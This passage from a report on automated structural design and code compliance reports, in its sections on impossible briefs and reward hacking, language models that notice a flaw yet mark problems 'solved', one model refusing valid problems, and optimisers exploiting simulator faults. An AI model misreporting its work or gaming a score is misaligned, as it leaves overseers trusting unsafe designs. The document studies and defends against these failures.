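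Zhang and colleagues studied ambiguous clauses and found that regulators had made some of them ambiguous on purpose. Others were ambiguous by accident, because the wording was loose or the writer assumed knowledge that every practitioner would have.

Accidental ambiguity can affect structural safety too. *AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on building knowledge, had a draft question about Chinese earthquake rules that mentioned a university. A mid-level engineer approved the question, but a senior reviewer pointed out that a "university" might or might not count as a "school", and that the required seismic grade depends on the answer. The reviewer reworded the question to refer to a primary school. Ambiguity in a real code can sensibly be fixed in a similar way, by asking the regulator which meaning applies and correcting the text.

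Deliberate ambiguity needs different treatment. Words such as "adequate", "reasonable" and "where practicable" let one clause cover buildings its drafters could not foresee, where a fixed number would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Officials can accept a slightly steeper ramp in a narrow historic building, or materials that did not exist when the clause was written. Flexible wording also keeps the designer responsible for the outcome, because a designer who must make something adequate cannot meet that duty just by pointing to a measurement. Dimyadi and colleagues accept that many such cases need human judgement, although they also list "where practicable" among their difficulties.

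A programmer who replaces "adequate" with a number so that the software will run is making law without the authority to do so. The designer can then optimise against that number, and nobody reading the report of passed checks will know where it came from. It is safer to leave the clause for a named person to decide, and to record the decision and the reasons for it. Dimyadi and colleagues want the official body that maintains the printed code, or a third party it certifies, to maintain the digital version as well. The regulator could then set a number where one is appropriate.

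The *Code on Accessibility in the Built Environment 2025* from Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA) adds a statement of functional intent at the start of each section or chapter. These statements explain the purpose of the rules, partly to guide designers who want to propose an alternative. A person or machine can use them to interpret an unclear clause, but they do not make the clause computable.

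### Language models that write and apply the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to language models. A model can write a program once, which then checks designs without the model, or it can read the building code and judge each design itself. A program gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can inspect it. A model's judgement has neither advantage, but it can handle wording that nobody has formalised.

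Alnuzha and Bloch tested program writing with gemini-3-pro-preview, a Google model, in January 2026. Their tool keeps approved rules in a library. Given 30 differently worded requests for the library's six rules, it chose the right rule every time. They then asked five times for each of four rules that the library did not contain.

| New rule | Correct results out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Ratio of a beam's span to its depth | 5 |
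| Minimum door width | 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outward | 3 |
| Bathroom doors do not hit furniture or fixtures | 1 |

The model did well on rules where it could look up a property and compare it with a limit, but badly on rules where it had to work out how objects are arranged in space. Five trials per rule is a small sample, since a method that succeeds only 55% of the time would still get five out of five in about one set of trials in twenty.

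The type of failure is more worrying than the rate. When code does not compile, the tool sends it back to the model with the error messages, for up to three attempts. Only one of the 20 requests never produced a program that ran. The other five failures compiled and ran but gave wrong answers. So about one in four of the 19 programs that ran was wrong, and nothing in its behaviour showed the error.

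Alnuzha and Bloch rely on the user to catch such errors before a rule enters the library for other projects. They suggest adding deliberate violations to a test model to see whether the rule finds them. One of their own tests shows why this is good advice. All the bathroom doors in that model opened outward, so a program that passed every door would have appeared correct. They did later run the successful rules on a second model, and the results matched a manual check. The tool also lets the user change a rule's threshold before running it. This is useful for applying a stricter company standard, but no automated designer should have that option.

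In the Munich study, Fuchs and colleagues wanted programs that would work on buildings the language model had never seen. They gave GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 16 rules to turn into programs. They used 12 building models: four for developing the programs, four for feedback and four for the final test. The correct answers came from Solibri's software. In each attempt, the model had up to 15 rounds of writing and running code. It received only general hints as feedback on the second group of buildings, so that it could not copy the answers into its code.

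They scored the programs with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged elements that really violate the rule) with recall (the share of real violations that the program flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect program scores 1. The average was 0.55 on the first group of buildings, 0.54 on the second and 0.40 on the unseen ones. Four rules scored 1 on the unseen buildings, including one that checks whether stairs connect to slabs, but five programs found none of the violations there. Rules that need extra geometry, such as the clear space in front of a door, averaged 0.21.

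One of the five was the rule on slab thickness, a very simple structural check. Its program had scored 1.00 on both earlier groups, but in the unseen buildings it missed all three slabs outside the permitted range because of the field named "Dicke". This kind of error was hard to notice because the task required each program to return a list of violating elements, with no way to report a slab whose thickness it could not find. Averaging the scores building by building can also hide the error. It gives this program 0.75, because three of the four unseen buildings had no faulty slabs. Fuchs and colleagues use the pooled score, which is 0.

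Solibri's answers are not an authoritative reading of the law either. Fuchs and colleagues point out that some of its checks combine several smaller rules that the instructions don't define exactly, so part of the gap may come from different interpretations of those rules. They expect a larger and more varied set of buildings to help.

*AECBench* tested the other approach, in which the model judges the design. Liang and colleagues wrote or collected 4,800 questions in Chinese and put them to nine models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and seven from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen-Turbo, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and Moonshot-v1-128k). For compliance checking, each model read a design case and chose the correct reason for the violation from four options. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 52.49% and GPT-4o scored 42.91%, compared with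 about 25% for guessing.

The models were also weak on tables, which contain many of a code's structural limits. On questions about these tables, such as the highest compression allowed in an earthquake-resisting wall, average accuracy was 45%. It rose to 73% when Liang and colleagues supplied a machine-readable version of the table that another model had produced from an image, and to 99% when experts rewrote the table as sentences. Most of the gap between 73% and 99% came from merged cells and other complex layouts that the automatic conversion got wrong. A code publisher could remove this source of error by releasing its tables as data.

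None of the three studies tested a model released in 2026, so their scores probably understate what the best current models can do. Stronger models should write better geometry code and may check whether a thickness is listed under another name. But they cannot recover data that nobody entered or decide what a regulator meant by "practicable".

### Singapore's CORENET X

CORENET X is the Singapore government's system for submitting building projects to several agencies at once. Project teams upload building models in IFC+SG, a national version of the open IFC file format. BCA's *Circular for Updates to CORENET X Implementation Plan* made this compulsory from 1 October 2025 for new projects with a gross floor area of at least 30,000 m², and set out a plan to extend it to all new projects a year later.

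BCA later narrowed that plan. Since 1 October 2026, the requirement has applied only to new projects above a floor-area threshold. BCA explains in *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures* that small projects usually involve fewer agencies and smaller firms, for which the costs of compulsory use may exceed the benefits. Projects covered by the requirement must be submitted through the system, but this does not mean that software approves the building.

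The automatic checking is more limited. CORENET X's *Model Checker* describes a tool for designers to run before they submit. It first checks that the file is valid, then that the model contains the mandatory properties and that the different disciplines' models line up. It then checks selected regulations, such as those on headroom and the size of bicycle parking spaces, if the necessary information is present. The first version will cover selected clauses, and coverage will expand in stages. The agencies have not yet given a release date.

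A narrower checker has already had a public trial. Solibri and AcePLP, a Singapore consultancy, developed it with BCA to test models against the accessibility code's requirements, including those for door clearances and ramp gradients. The checker links each problem to the relevant clause. The trial was due to run from 24 November 2025 to 24 May 2026, according to DailyCADCAM's *Solibri, AcePLP Launch Compliance Checker Beta for Singapore's Accessibility Code* (2025).

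Singapore shows that a government can require standardised building models and check them against some rules. None of these examples concerns strength or stability, so they are not yet evidence about structural safety. According to BCA's *Appointing Project Members*, the qualified persons who lead a submission keep the same statutory responsibilities as before.

### Grenfell Tower and the limits of guidance

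On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, over combustible foam insulation.

English law dealt with the hazard in a single performance-based sentence, Requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations, which requires external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. The detail was in Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety. Under the Building Act 1984, following an approved document counts as evidence in a designer's favour but does not prove compliance.

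For the outer surface of tall buildings, the guidance specified a rating called Class 0, based on small-scale tests of how a surface burns. A panel with a thin aluminium face could obtain this rating even if its core was plastic. In 2001, panels with this kind of core burned violently in a large-scale test for the government, yet the guidance kept Class 0. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first report, in 2019, concluded that the tower's outer walls had not met B4(1) and had actively promoted the spread of fire. Its final report, in September 2024, found the guidance itself defective and criticised the industry for treating it as a definitive statement of the law.

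Grenfell is only a partial example of a design that followed the guidance but broke the law, because Approved Document B also said that insulation in tall buildings should be of limited combustibility, and the foam used there was not. The Inquiry blamed several manufacturers for misleading the market and found serious failings by the architect, the contractors and the building control body. A perfect check against the guidance would have caught the insulation but might well have passed the panels. The paragraph on insulation also covered "filler material", and after the fire experts disagreed about whether that included a panel's plastic core.

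Software that encoded only Approved Document B would repeat the industry's mistake for every building it checked. It would have a rule for Class 0 but none for B4(1), because "adequately" sets no numerical limit, and its report would not show that the legal duty was missing. The Inquiry recommended that each section of the guidance carry a clear warning that the legal requirements are in the regulations and that following the guidance may not satisfy them. A compliance checker can also list B4(1) as a separate requirement and keep it open until a competent person has recorded why the wall will resist the spread of fire on a building of that height.

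## Writing the requirements the code leaves out

A design can satisfy every clause of a building code and still be unsafe, because code writers cover only the hazards and kinds of building they have in mind. They may never have considered a gas explosion, or may have assumed that a tower stands on columns at its corners. New materials make such omissions more likely. *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* (Lawrence, 2023) points out that most structural codes were written when timber buildings were smaller and simpler.

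An automated designer's brief therefore needs to include the requirements that the code leaves out. Two well-known towers, one that partly collapsed and one that welders secretly strengthened, suggest what those requirements should be.

### Ronan Point

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in east London whose walls and floors were large prefabricated concrete panels. At about 5.45 a.m. on 16 May 1968, two months after it opened, a tenant on the 18th floor struck a match and ignited gas leaking from a faulty nut behind the cooker. Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968) summarises the public inquiry's account of the collapse that followed, in which four people died. The explosion blew out an outer wall that held up the corner of the floor above. That corner fell, the walls and floors over it came down in turn, and their weight and impact broke every floor below, down to the podium.

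The inquiry found that the extent of the collapse was inherent in the design. The local authority had certified that the block met the by-laws of the time, but the housing minister told Parliament in November that those by-laws had proved unsatisfactory (Hansard, 1968). He expected officials to appraise as many as 200 other blocks. The inquiry said that people who worked with this kind of construction had a "blind spot" and wrongly believed that a building must be safe if it complied with the regulations.

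Some engineers knew of the danger. A European concrete committee had warned its members of progressive collapse in large-panel buildings in a July 1967 report, according to a written answer in Hansard (1968). The warning was not in the code, but a designer that also searched the technical literature might have found it.

The inquiry recommended steel ties between the panels and a layout that gives loads another route if one part fails. Rules against disproportionate collapse, meaning a collapse far larger than its cause, followed. The Scottish Government's *Building standards technical handbooks* for 2005 to 2017 include a version that software can run. For a mid-rise building, the engineer either provides horizontal and vertical ties or removes each supporting column, or each set length of load-bearing wall, from the calculation one at a time. After each removal the building must remain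 stable, the damage must not spread beyond the adjacent storeys, and on any storey

floor area at risk of collapse ≤ the smaller of 15% of the storey's area and 100 m²

On a storey of 500 m², the damage limit is 75 m². If removing a member causes more damage than this, the member becomes a "key element", and the engineer must design it to withstand 34 kN/m², or about 3.5 tonnes per square metre. A program can routinely check all 480 removals for a 12-storey building with 40 columns per storey, which would be tedious by hand.

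This test applies regardless of what destroys the column. The European standard that the handbook follows includes "the consequences of human error" among the events a robust structure should survive, so column removal partly covers the gross errors that the reliability index leaves out. It gives less protection against an error the designer repeats in every column, because the calculation keeps the remaining columns at full strength.

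Removing one column at a time may also be too mild a test. The 1995 Oklahoma City bomb destroyed three columns, and nearly half of the building then collapsed, according to NIST's *New Building Standard Paves the Way for Collapse-Resistant Structures* (2023). Blocks of flats above 15 storeys, such as Ronan Point, belong to the highest class in the UK Government's *Approved Document A*. For that class, the Scottish handbook requires a risk assessment of normal and abnormal hazards, so someone has to decide which hazards to include.

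In the United States, designers do not usually consider gas explosions or vehicle impacts. The first national standard on disproportionate collapse, ASCE 76-23, was published only in 2023. NIST described it as voluntary, although states and cities may adopt it later. An American brief that requires only compliance with the building code may therefore omit protection against a collapse like the one at Ronan Point.

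### Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey office tower in Manhattan, opened in 1977. Its four outer columns, each nine storeys high, stand at the middle of the building's sides because a church occupied one corner of the site. Diagonal steel braces carry the wind load down to these columns.

In June 1978, after a student asked about the columns, the structural engineer William LeMessurier checked the braces for diagonal winds. New York's code had required him to consider only wind blowing straight at a face. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the first public account, reports that he calculated a 40% higher force in half of the braces. The increase would have mattered little with the welded joints he had specified, but the steel contractor had proposed cheaper bolts, and LeMessurier's New York office had agreed without telling him.

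The bolts have to resist the pull of the wind minus the squeeze from the building's own weight, and the squeeze does not grow when the wind does. With units chosen to match Morgenstern's percentages:

wind on a face: 100 − 75 = 25

diagonal wind: 140 − 75 = 65

A 40% rise in wind force therefore becomes a 160% rise in the force on the bolts. The design team had also classed the braces as trusses instead of columns, which exempted the joints from a safety factor. LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint had a 1 in 16 chance of occurring in any year. At that rate, the tower would have had about a 4% chance of lasting 50 years. A heavy damper at the top of the tower would reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity, which a storm could cut off. Between August and October 1978, welders fixed steel plates over the joints at night while the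 offices stayed in use, and the public did not learn why until 1995.

Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) later disputed how dangerous the diagonal winds were. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building*, they analysed a similar tower using pressures measured in a Japanese wind tunnel. Diagonal wind put 20 to 30% less force on the tower's legs than wind on a face, and the load on the braces was similarly lower. In one brace, the ratio of demand to capacity was 0.82 for wind on a face and 0.61 for diagonal wind. They had neither the original wind-tunnel data nor a full set of drawings, and they modelled the surroundings as open ground instead of Manhattan.

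One member of the team later obtained the original wind-tunnel results. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh concludes that LeMessurier had treated a diagonal wind as two full face winds peaking at the same instant, which does not happen in real winds. He notes that the American loading standard now applies 75% of each load when two act together. That rule still gives 1.5 times the face-wind force in a brace that both loads strain equally, so a designer using it today could also find that diagonal wind is the worse case.

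Neither study recalculated the bolted joints, and the missing safety factor would have weakened them in wind from any direction. LeMessurier's estimate of 1 in 16 was probably too high, but the joints may still have been inadequate.

The brief for an unusually shaped tower should therefore require checks for wind from every direction, perhaps in steps of 10°, using forces that occur at the same moment, and a new check whenever anyone changes the type of joint. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of a recent book on the case, suggests that the fragmented building process may be as much to blame as any one person. LeMessurier said he never knew who had done the calculations for the bolts.

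### Requirements to add to the brief

The table lists seven requirements that codes cover unevenly, with a possible test for each. The client and the responsible engineer have to supply the numbers.

| Requirement | Test | Hard limit or trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative load paths | Remove each column or length of wall in turn. Any collapse stays within the stated floor area. | Hard limit |
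| Ductile failure with warning | Increase the load in the analysis until something fails. Steel stretches and floors sag by a stated amount before any joint snaps or column punches through a slab. | Hard limit |
| Access for inspection | For each joint whose failure could bring down others, show how an inspector can see or measure it without cutting into load-bearing material. | Hard limit for these joints, trade-off elsewhere |
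| Durability | Deduct the corrosion and decay expected over the stated life, such as 50 years. The structure still meets its target reliability. | Hard limit for the stated life, trade-off beyond it |
| Tolerance of building error | Repeat the strength checks with stated mistakes, such as top steel 30 mm too low or one bar in four missing. Nothing collapses. | Hard limit |
| Later changes of use | Add a stated extra load to each floor, roof and deck. Every check still passes. | Hard limit for changes the client expects, trade-off for others |
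| Temporary stages | Repeat the checks at each stage of building, with wet concrete, stored materials and only the braces then in place. | Hard limit |

The test for building error can change a design considerably. At Champlain Towers South, top steel placed too low reduced the effective depth of the slab by 14%. A slab that uses 90% of its punching capacity as drawn would use about 105% with the same mistake. The brief has to state whether the code's partial factors stay in this calculation. Keeping them preserves the usual reserve even if workers make the mistake. Leaving them out shows only whether the slab would probably stand, which may be enough for a rare and severe error.

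Nothing leads an optimiser to leave room for inspectors unless the brief requires it, because access takes up space without reducing any calculated force. At Citicorp Center, access was partly luck. Welders could reach the joints by removing plasterboard because the architect had insisted on hiding the braces inside the building's skin. At Champlain Towers South, workers would have had to break into the concrete to see how deep the steel lay.

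Changes of use are difficult because the people who make them may never see the original brief. Lawrence warns that engineers who add storeys to an existing building tend to focus on the modest extra weight and forget the much larger increase in wind load. If the wind pressure is the same at every height, the overturning moment grows with the square of the height, so adding two storeys to a ten-storey building adds about 20% to the weight but 44% to the overturning moment. The rules for such work may also be disputed. The UK Government's *Building regulations determination* describes an applicant who argued that an extra storey did not have to comply with the rule on disproportionate collapse, while accepting that it could increase the risk. The original designer can help by recording the allowance for future loads in the building information model, where the next designer, human or automated,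 should find it.

Temporary stages need their own row because a building may not be stable until it is finished. For example, a wall panel that relies on the floor above for support lacks it until that floor is in place. About half of the British deaths that Thoft-Christensen counted occurred during construction.

### Hard limits and weighted goals

A designer has to balance cost, carbon emissions and safety, and the easiest way to program this is to add them into one score. Suppose that a lower score is better, that carbon costs £100 a tonne, and that a penalty of £2 million applies to the shortfall, which is the amount by which the worst demand-to-capacity ratio exceeds 1:

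score = cost + £100 × tonnes of carbon + £2,000,000 × shortfall

Design A costs £10 million, emits 2,000 tonnes and has no shortfall. Design B uses thinner slabs, costs £9.8 million and emits 1,700 tonnes, but its worst member carries 10% more than the code allows.

A: £10,000,000 + £200,000 + £0 = £10,200,000

B: £9,800,000 + £170,000 + £200,000 = £10,170,000

The optimiser chooses B, because the £230,000 it saves in cost and carbon outweighs the £200,000 penalty for breaking the code. Raising the penalty to £3 million makes A the better choice. On a larger project, the same 10% shortfall might save more than £3 million, and the optimiser would choose the unsafe design again. A large enough saving can outweigh any fixed penalty.

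Averaging the margins has a similar effect. If nine columns each have 10% to spare and the tenth falls short by 40%, the average margin is +5%, even though the tenth column may collapse. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by using the smallest margin.

The safer form keeps safety out of the score:

minimise cost + £100 × tonnes of carbon

subject to demand / capacity ≤ 1 for every member, and a pass on every hard limit in the brief

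The optimiser then uses cost and carbon only to choose between acceptable designs. The score can also include comfort, a longer life than the client needs and spare capacity for unlikely uses, once the design meets the minimum for each. If nobody wrote a requirement down, the optimiser may still exploit the omission.

Hard limits also contain trade-offs. JCSS, for example, sets lower reliability targets where safety costs more. But people make those trade-offs before the design starts and can be held to account for them, whereas a system that optimizes a weighted score makes new ones in each design without reporting them.

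The American military has a procedure for openly relaxing such a limit. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Clarification of Policies and Guidance Associated with Disproportionate Collapse* (2026) explains that a change to ASCE 76-23 will noticeably reduce the number of projects that need protection against disproportionate collapse. Teams whose designs were already more than 35% complete may adopt the new criteria, but they must first consult security planners and other stakeholders and document a formal decision. The bulletin acknowledges that less protection may save money and will mean accepting more risk. A brief for an automated designer could likewise require that any change to a hard limit be made in writing by a named person, not by the optimiser.

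### When the brief cannot be met

Hard limits sometimes conflict. A client may want a thin floor and a corner with no columns, while the column-removal test requires a deeper beam there. The system should then stop and mark no design as acceptable. Its report should name the smallest set of requirements that cannot all be met, state how far the closest design falls short, and list changes to the brief that would resolve the conflict. It can include the closest design for discussion if the file is clearly marked as failing.

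Language models do not always stop, even when they notice the problem. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a copy with one value or assumption changed to make it physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load or a turbine disk spinning faster than its bursting speed. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to one part in a million.

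The models worked from text alone, without tools, and the prompt included no warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it withheld an answer.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. In all 12, the model stated the flaw. In 11, it then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". The numbers in the twelfth reply did not fit any possible state of the beam.

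Eight of the 11 replies came from one type of problem, in which a beam lies on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. In one example, the loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading there of 2.84 mm downward. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and replied "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the rest and reported "solved". A human engineer might also set aside a suspicious reading, and anyone who read the whole reply would see that Fable 5.1 had done so, but software that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part of the answer.

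Models that solved more problems were not always better at rejecting impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while the older Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. A refusal also did not always mean the model had found a flaw. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was hard to do by hand.

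Yang and Wang then retested four Anthropic models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. They also reran the original format for comparison. A usage limit cut the Sonnet 5 run short, so its figures cover only 16 pairs.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, old → new format | Valid problems solved, old → new format |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
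| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Rejections rose significantly in every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. Three models solved fewer valid problems. With so few pairs, none of these declines is statistically significant by itself, but they deserve attention because they may affect safety too. Sonnet 5.5 rejected no valid problem under the new format, so the five it failed to solve had wrong or missing answers. Sonnet 5.5 handled both versions correctly in 25 pairs, down from 26, while Opus 5 went from 12 pairs to 30.

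Opus 5's results under the old format also varied, with 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems rejected in three runs, then only 12 about a day later with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much. AI raters judged whether each reply stated the flaw, and the study did not test agents that can run structural software, so these rates may not carry over to building design.

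### The status field and the right to stop

"Solved" and "cannot solve" leave no place for a design that works only because the system changed the brief. Four statuses would separate the cases that matter:

- "Solved as stated" means that the design meets every hard limit with the inputs in the brief.
- "Solved after changes" comes with a list of every input or requirement that the system altered.
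- "Brief impossible" comes with the conflicting requirements and the evidence that they conflict.
- "Not completed" covers missing data, a failed calculation or a lack of time.

A design should move on to the next check automatically only if the system reports it as "solved as stated", and the system should not be the only one to check that status. A separate program can compare the loads, spans, supports and materials in the final calculation with those in the brief, and withdraw the status if any differ. In the beam example, it would find that the brief gives 2.84 mm downward where the solution has 3.49 mm upward. Yang and Wang also suggest a verifier that can refuse an answer, an explicit request to check the problem's assumptions, and a status for flawed problems.

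The right to stop also depends on how developers score the system. If a finished design earns credit and a correct refusal earns none, training will favour finishing. Giving full credit for every refusal would encourage the system to give up on hard but valid briefs, as gpt-oss-120b did. Developers can avoid both problems by pairing each possible brief with an impossible one and giving credit only when the system solves the first and rejects the second. They should repeat the test whenever the model, the provider's service or the answer format changes.

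A stop also has to take effect outside the design software. The system should not release drawings for fabrication until a person with the authority to change the brief has changed it. Until then, no other agent should be able to restart the job without the troublesome requirement.

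## Testing the objective for loopholes

A design system receives even a complete brief as a score and a simulator, and an optimiser can exploit an error in either. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes it as a search finding an unexpected way to maximise its score without achieving the goal behind it. In one early experiment, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward, hoping they would evolve to walk, but they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over.

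Structural engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades in topology optimisation, a method that decides where to place material within a given space.

### How topology optimisation works

Koga, Koga and Homma (2013), in *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures*, set out the usual "density" method. It has six steps:

1. Divide the space into small, equal cells. Fix the loads, the supports and the share of the space that material may fill.
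2. Give each cell a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid).
3. Set each cell's stiffness to E(ρ) = ρ^p E₀, where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and p is usually 3.
4. Solve KU = F for the movements U, where F is the loads and K is the stiffness of all the cells combined.
5. Calculate the compliance, c = FᵀU, which adds up each load times the movement at that load. A lower compliance means a stiffer structure.
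6. Shift material from cells where it reduces c only a little to cells where it reduces c more, keeping the total fixed. Repeat from step 4 until the design settles.

The exponent p discourages half-filled cells, which a factory could not easily make. With p = 3, a cell at half density uses half the material of a solid cell but has only one-eighth its stiffness, so the optimiser does better with cells that are solid or empty.

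The method is compact enough for a student exercise. *A 99 line topology optimization code written in MATLAB* (Sigmund, 2001) presents a teaching program that runs from a single command. It also suggests extensions for students, including designing for more than one set of loads.

### Checkerboards

Koga and colleagues ran the method on a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end and loaded at the other, using a grid of 80 by 40 cells. Large areas of the result alternated between solid and empty cells, like a chessboard. Its calculated compliance was slightly lower than that of a design with continuous members, so it scored better on the optimiser's objective.

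A real checkerboard would be very weak because its solid squares touch only at their corners. The calculation overestimates its stiffness because each four-cornered cell can deform in only a few simple ways and shares its corner points with its neighbours. Forces therefore pass through a simulated corner contact far more easily than they could in real material.

The usual remedy is a filter. Before step 6, the program replaces the benefit of adding material to each cell with a weighted average over the cells nearby, where

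weight = filter radius − distance between cell centres

With an averaging radius of 1.5 cells, a cell's own value counts for 39% of the average, each of the four cells beside it for 13%, and each diagonal neighbour for about 2%. An isolated solid cell then has little advantage over the empty cells next to it, and the checkerboard disappears.

Without a filter, the problem has no best design in general. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) explains that each finer mesh produces thinner members, without end. In *Filters in topology optimization*, Bourdin (2001) proved that a best design exists when the densities are filtered, and that finite element results converge as the mesh gets finer. Koga and colleagues used a filter but still got different designs on different meshes. They had kept the filter radius at about 1.5 cells, so its physical size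 shrank with the cells. An engineer can avoid this by specifying the radius in millimetres.

### A frame tuned to one load

A design can also be wrong because the list of loads is incomplete, even if the calculation is correct. Take a square frame of four bars joined by pins, 3 m on each side, with its bottom corners fixed to the ground. Each top corner carries a downward load of 100 kN, about the weight of ten tonnes. The two columns carry 100 kN each and the other bars carry nothing. A diagonal would also carry nothing, so an optimiser given only these loads would leave it out.

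A 5 kN sideways force now acts on one top corner. The columns are vertical bars on pins, which can only push or pull along their own length, so they supply no sideways force. The force in the top bar must be 5 kN to balance the load at that corner, but the same force must be zero at the far corner, where nothing can balance it. No set of bar forces satisfies both conditions, so the frame folds over.

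With a diagonal at 45°, the forces balance:

force in diagonal = 5 / cos 45° ≈ 7.1 kN

One column also takes an extra 5 kN. If the steel in each bar is proportional to the force it carries times its length, resisting the push from one side adds about 10% to the steel in the frame. The optimiser avoids this extra steel by leaving out the part that keeps the frame upright.

An ordinary analysis program would usually stop with an error on such a frame because the frame's equations have no unique solution. Topology programs don't give this error because they assign empty cells a tiny stiffness, which keeps the equations solvable. Some methods assume a frame that cannot fold in this way. *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties* (2025) starts from one, although it allows for frames that differ slightly from their drawings. A specification should therefore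 require a separate stability check.

Kočvara (2013), in *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads*, offers a systematic remedy. One example has a single horizontal load of 10 units, for which the best design is a single horizontal bar. Kočvara then allows a vertical push of up to 3 units and measures

vulnerability = compliance under the worst allowed load / compliance under the worst load used in the design

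The single bar had infinite vulnerability. The algorithm adds the worst load to its list and redesigns the structure. After it added an upward push, the new design still had a vulnerability of 2.25 to a downward push. With both pushes on the list, the vulnerability fell to 1.00. The final structure used the same amount of material and was 38% more flexible under the original load.

The process could stop there because Kočvara had defined in advance which loads were possible. The work began with a remark from an engineer whose firm always tilts the loads by up to 30 degrees when it uses off-the-shelf topology software.

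### Solar panels that floated

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes how a Google Research team used a language model to search for solar structures that collect more energy than flat panels, which catch little light when the sun is low. The model wrote programs that placed triangular panels inside a box. A simulator modelled the sun's path over Boston on 21 June in six-minute steps, traced rays from points on each panel towards the sun to find the shadows, and added up the day's energy. The search kept the better programs and prompted the model to improve them.

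The first designs appeared to be about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of their panels hung in mid-air near the top of the box, where light could pass underneath them. The simulator modeled light but not gravity, so the score didn't depend on whether the panels were supported.

Antigravity, Google's coding agent, spotted the problem and proposed a patch. The new check starts with the triangles that touch the ground, moves to every triangle that shares a corner with one of them, and continues until it can reach no more. If any triangle remains unreached, the design receives a large penalty. This rules out floating panels, but it tests only whether panels are connected. A heavy panel hanging from a single corner would pass, even though a strong wind might tear it off.

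The search then found a flaw in the ray tracer by producing slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. At such small gaps, rounding and the spacing of the test points caused the simulator to miss panels that should have blocked the light, so it could count the same sunlight for several panels. The search also placed panels outside the box to avoid shadows. Brenner and colleagues report adding overlap penalties and strict boundary checks, but they give no details of the overlap rule. The instructions to the model state that any point outside the box reduces the score to zero.

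After the patches, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, using five times the panel area. It collected 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. Much of the original gain had therefore come from errors, although the first runs may have had different area limits.

Patching after the fact removes only the exploits that somebody has recognised. The slivers appeared after the team had dealt with the floating panels, and the procedure doesn't show that the final designs are free of other exploits. The searches also covered only about 200 candidates. When Brenner and colleagues raised the area limit from five times the base to twenty, the best yield fell slightly. The earlier design was still allowed, so a complete search could not have done worse, although they suggest a physical ceiling. A search that misses good designs can also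 miss exploits, which a longer search may find.

The final designs were also tuned to a single day, which the team chose for illustration. One has partitions tilted at 19 degrees to match the noon sun on the summer solstice. As with the square frame, nobody scored the design under other conditions, such as December sun or a gale.

A limit from physics can catch exploits that nobody has thought of. No arrangement of panels can absorb more direct sunlight than enters the box, so a score above that amount must be wrong. This limit would not catch floating panels, because they don't violate the laws of optics.

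### Faults in other simulators

*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) uses a limit of this kind in some of its tasks, which ask AI agents to design instruments that direct beams of neutrons. Ding and Do also tried to exploit their own scoring before relying on it, and found nine faults. In one task, the designer chooses the size of two pinholes. Opening both as far as possible, which takes no skill, let the beam leak around the block meant to stop it, and the detector counted the leak as signal. One such design scored 11,992 times its target. Of 35 stored "best" designs, 22 owed their scores to leaks, so the targets based on them were also wrong.

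An earlier attempt to prevent leaks set an upper limit on the width of the beam pattern, which could not work because a leak makes the pattern narrower. Ding and Do replaced it with both an upper and a lower limit, and later added a direct check of the geometry.

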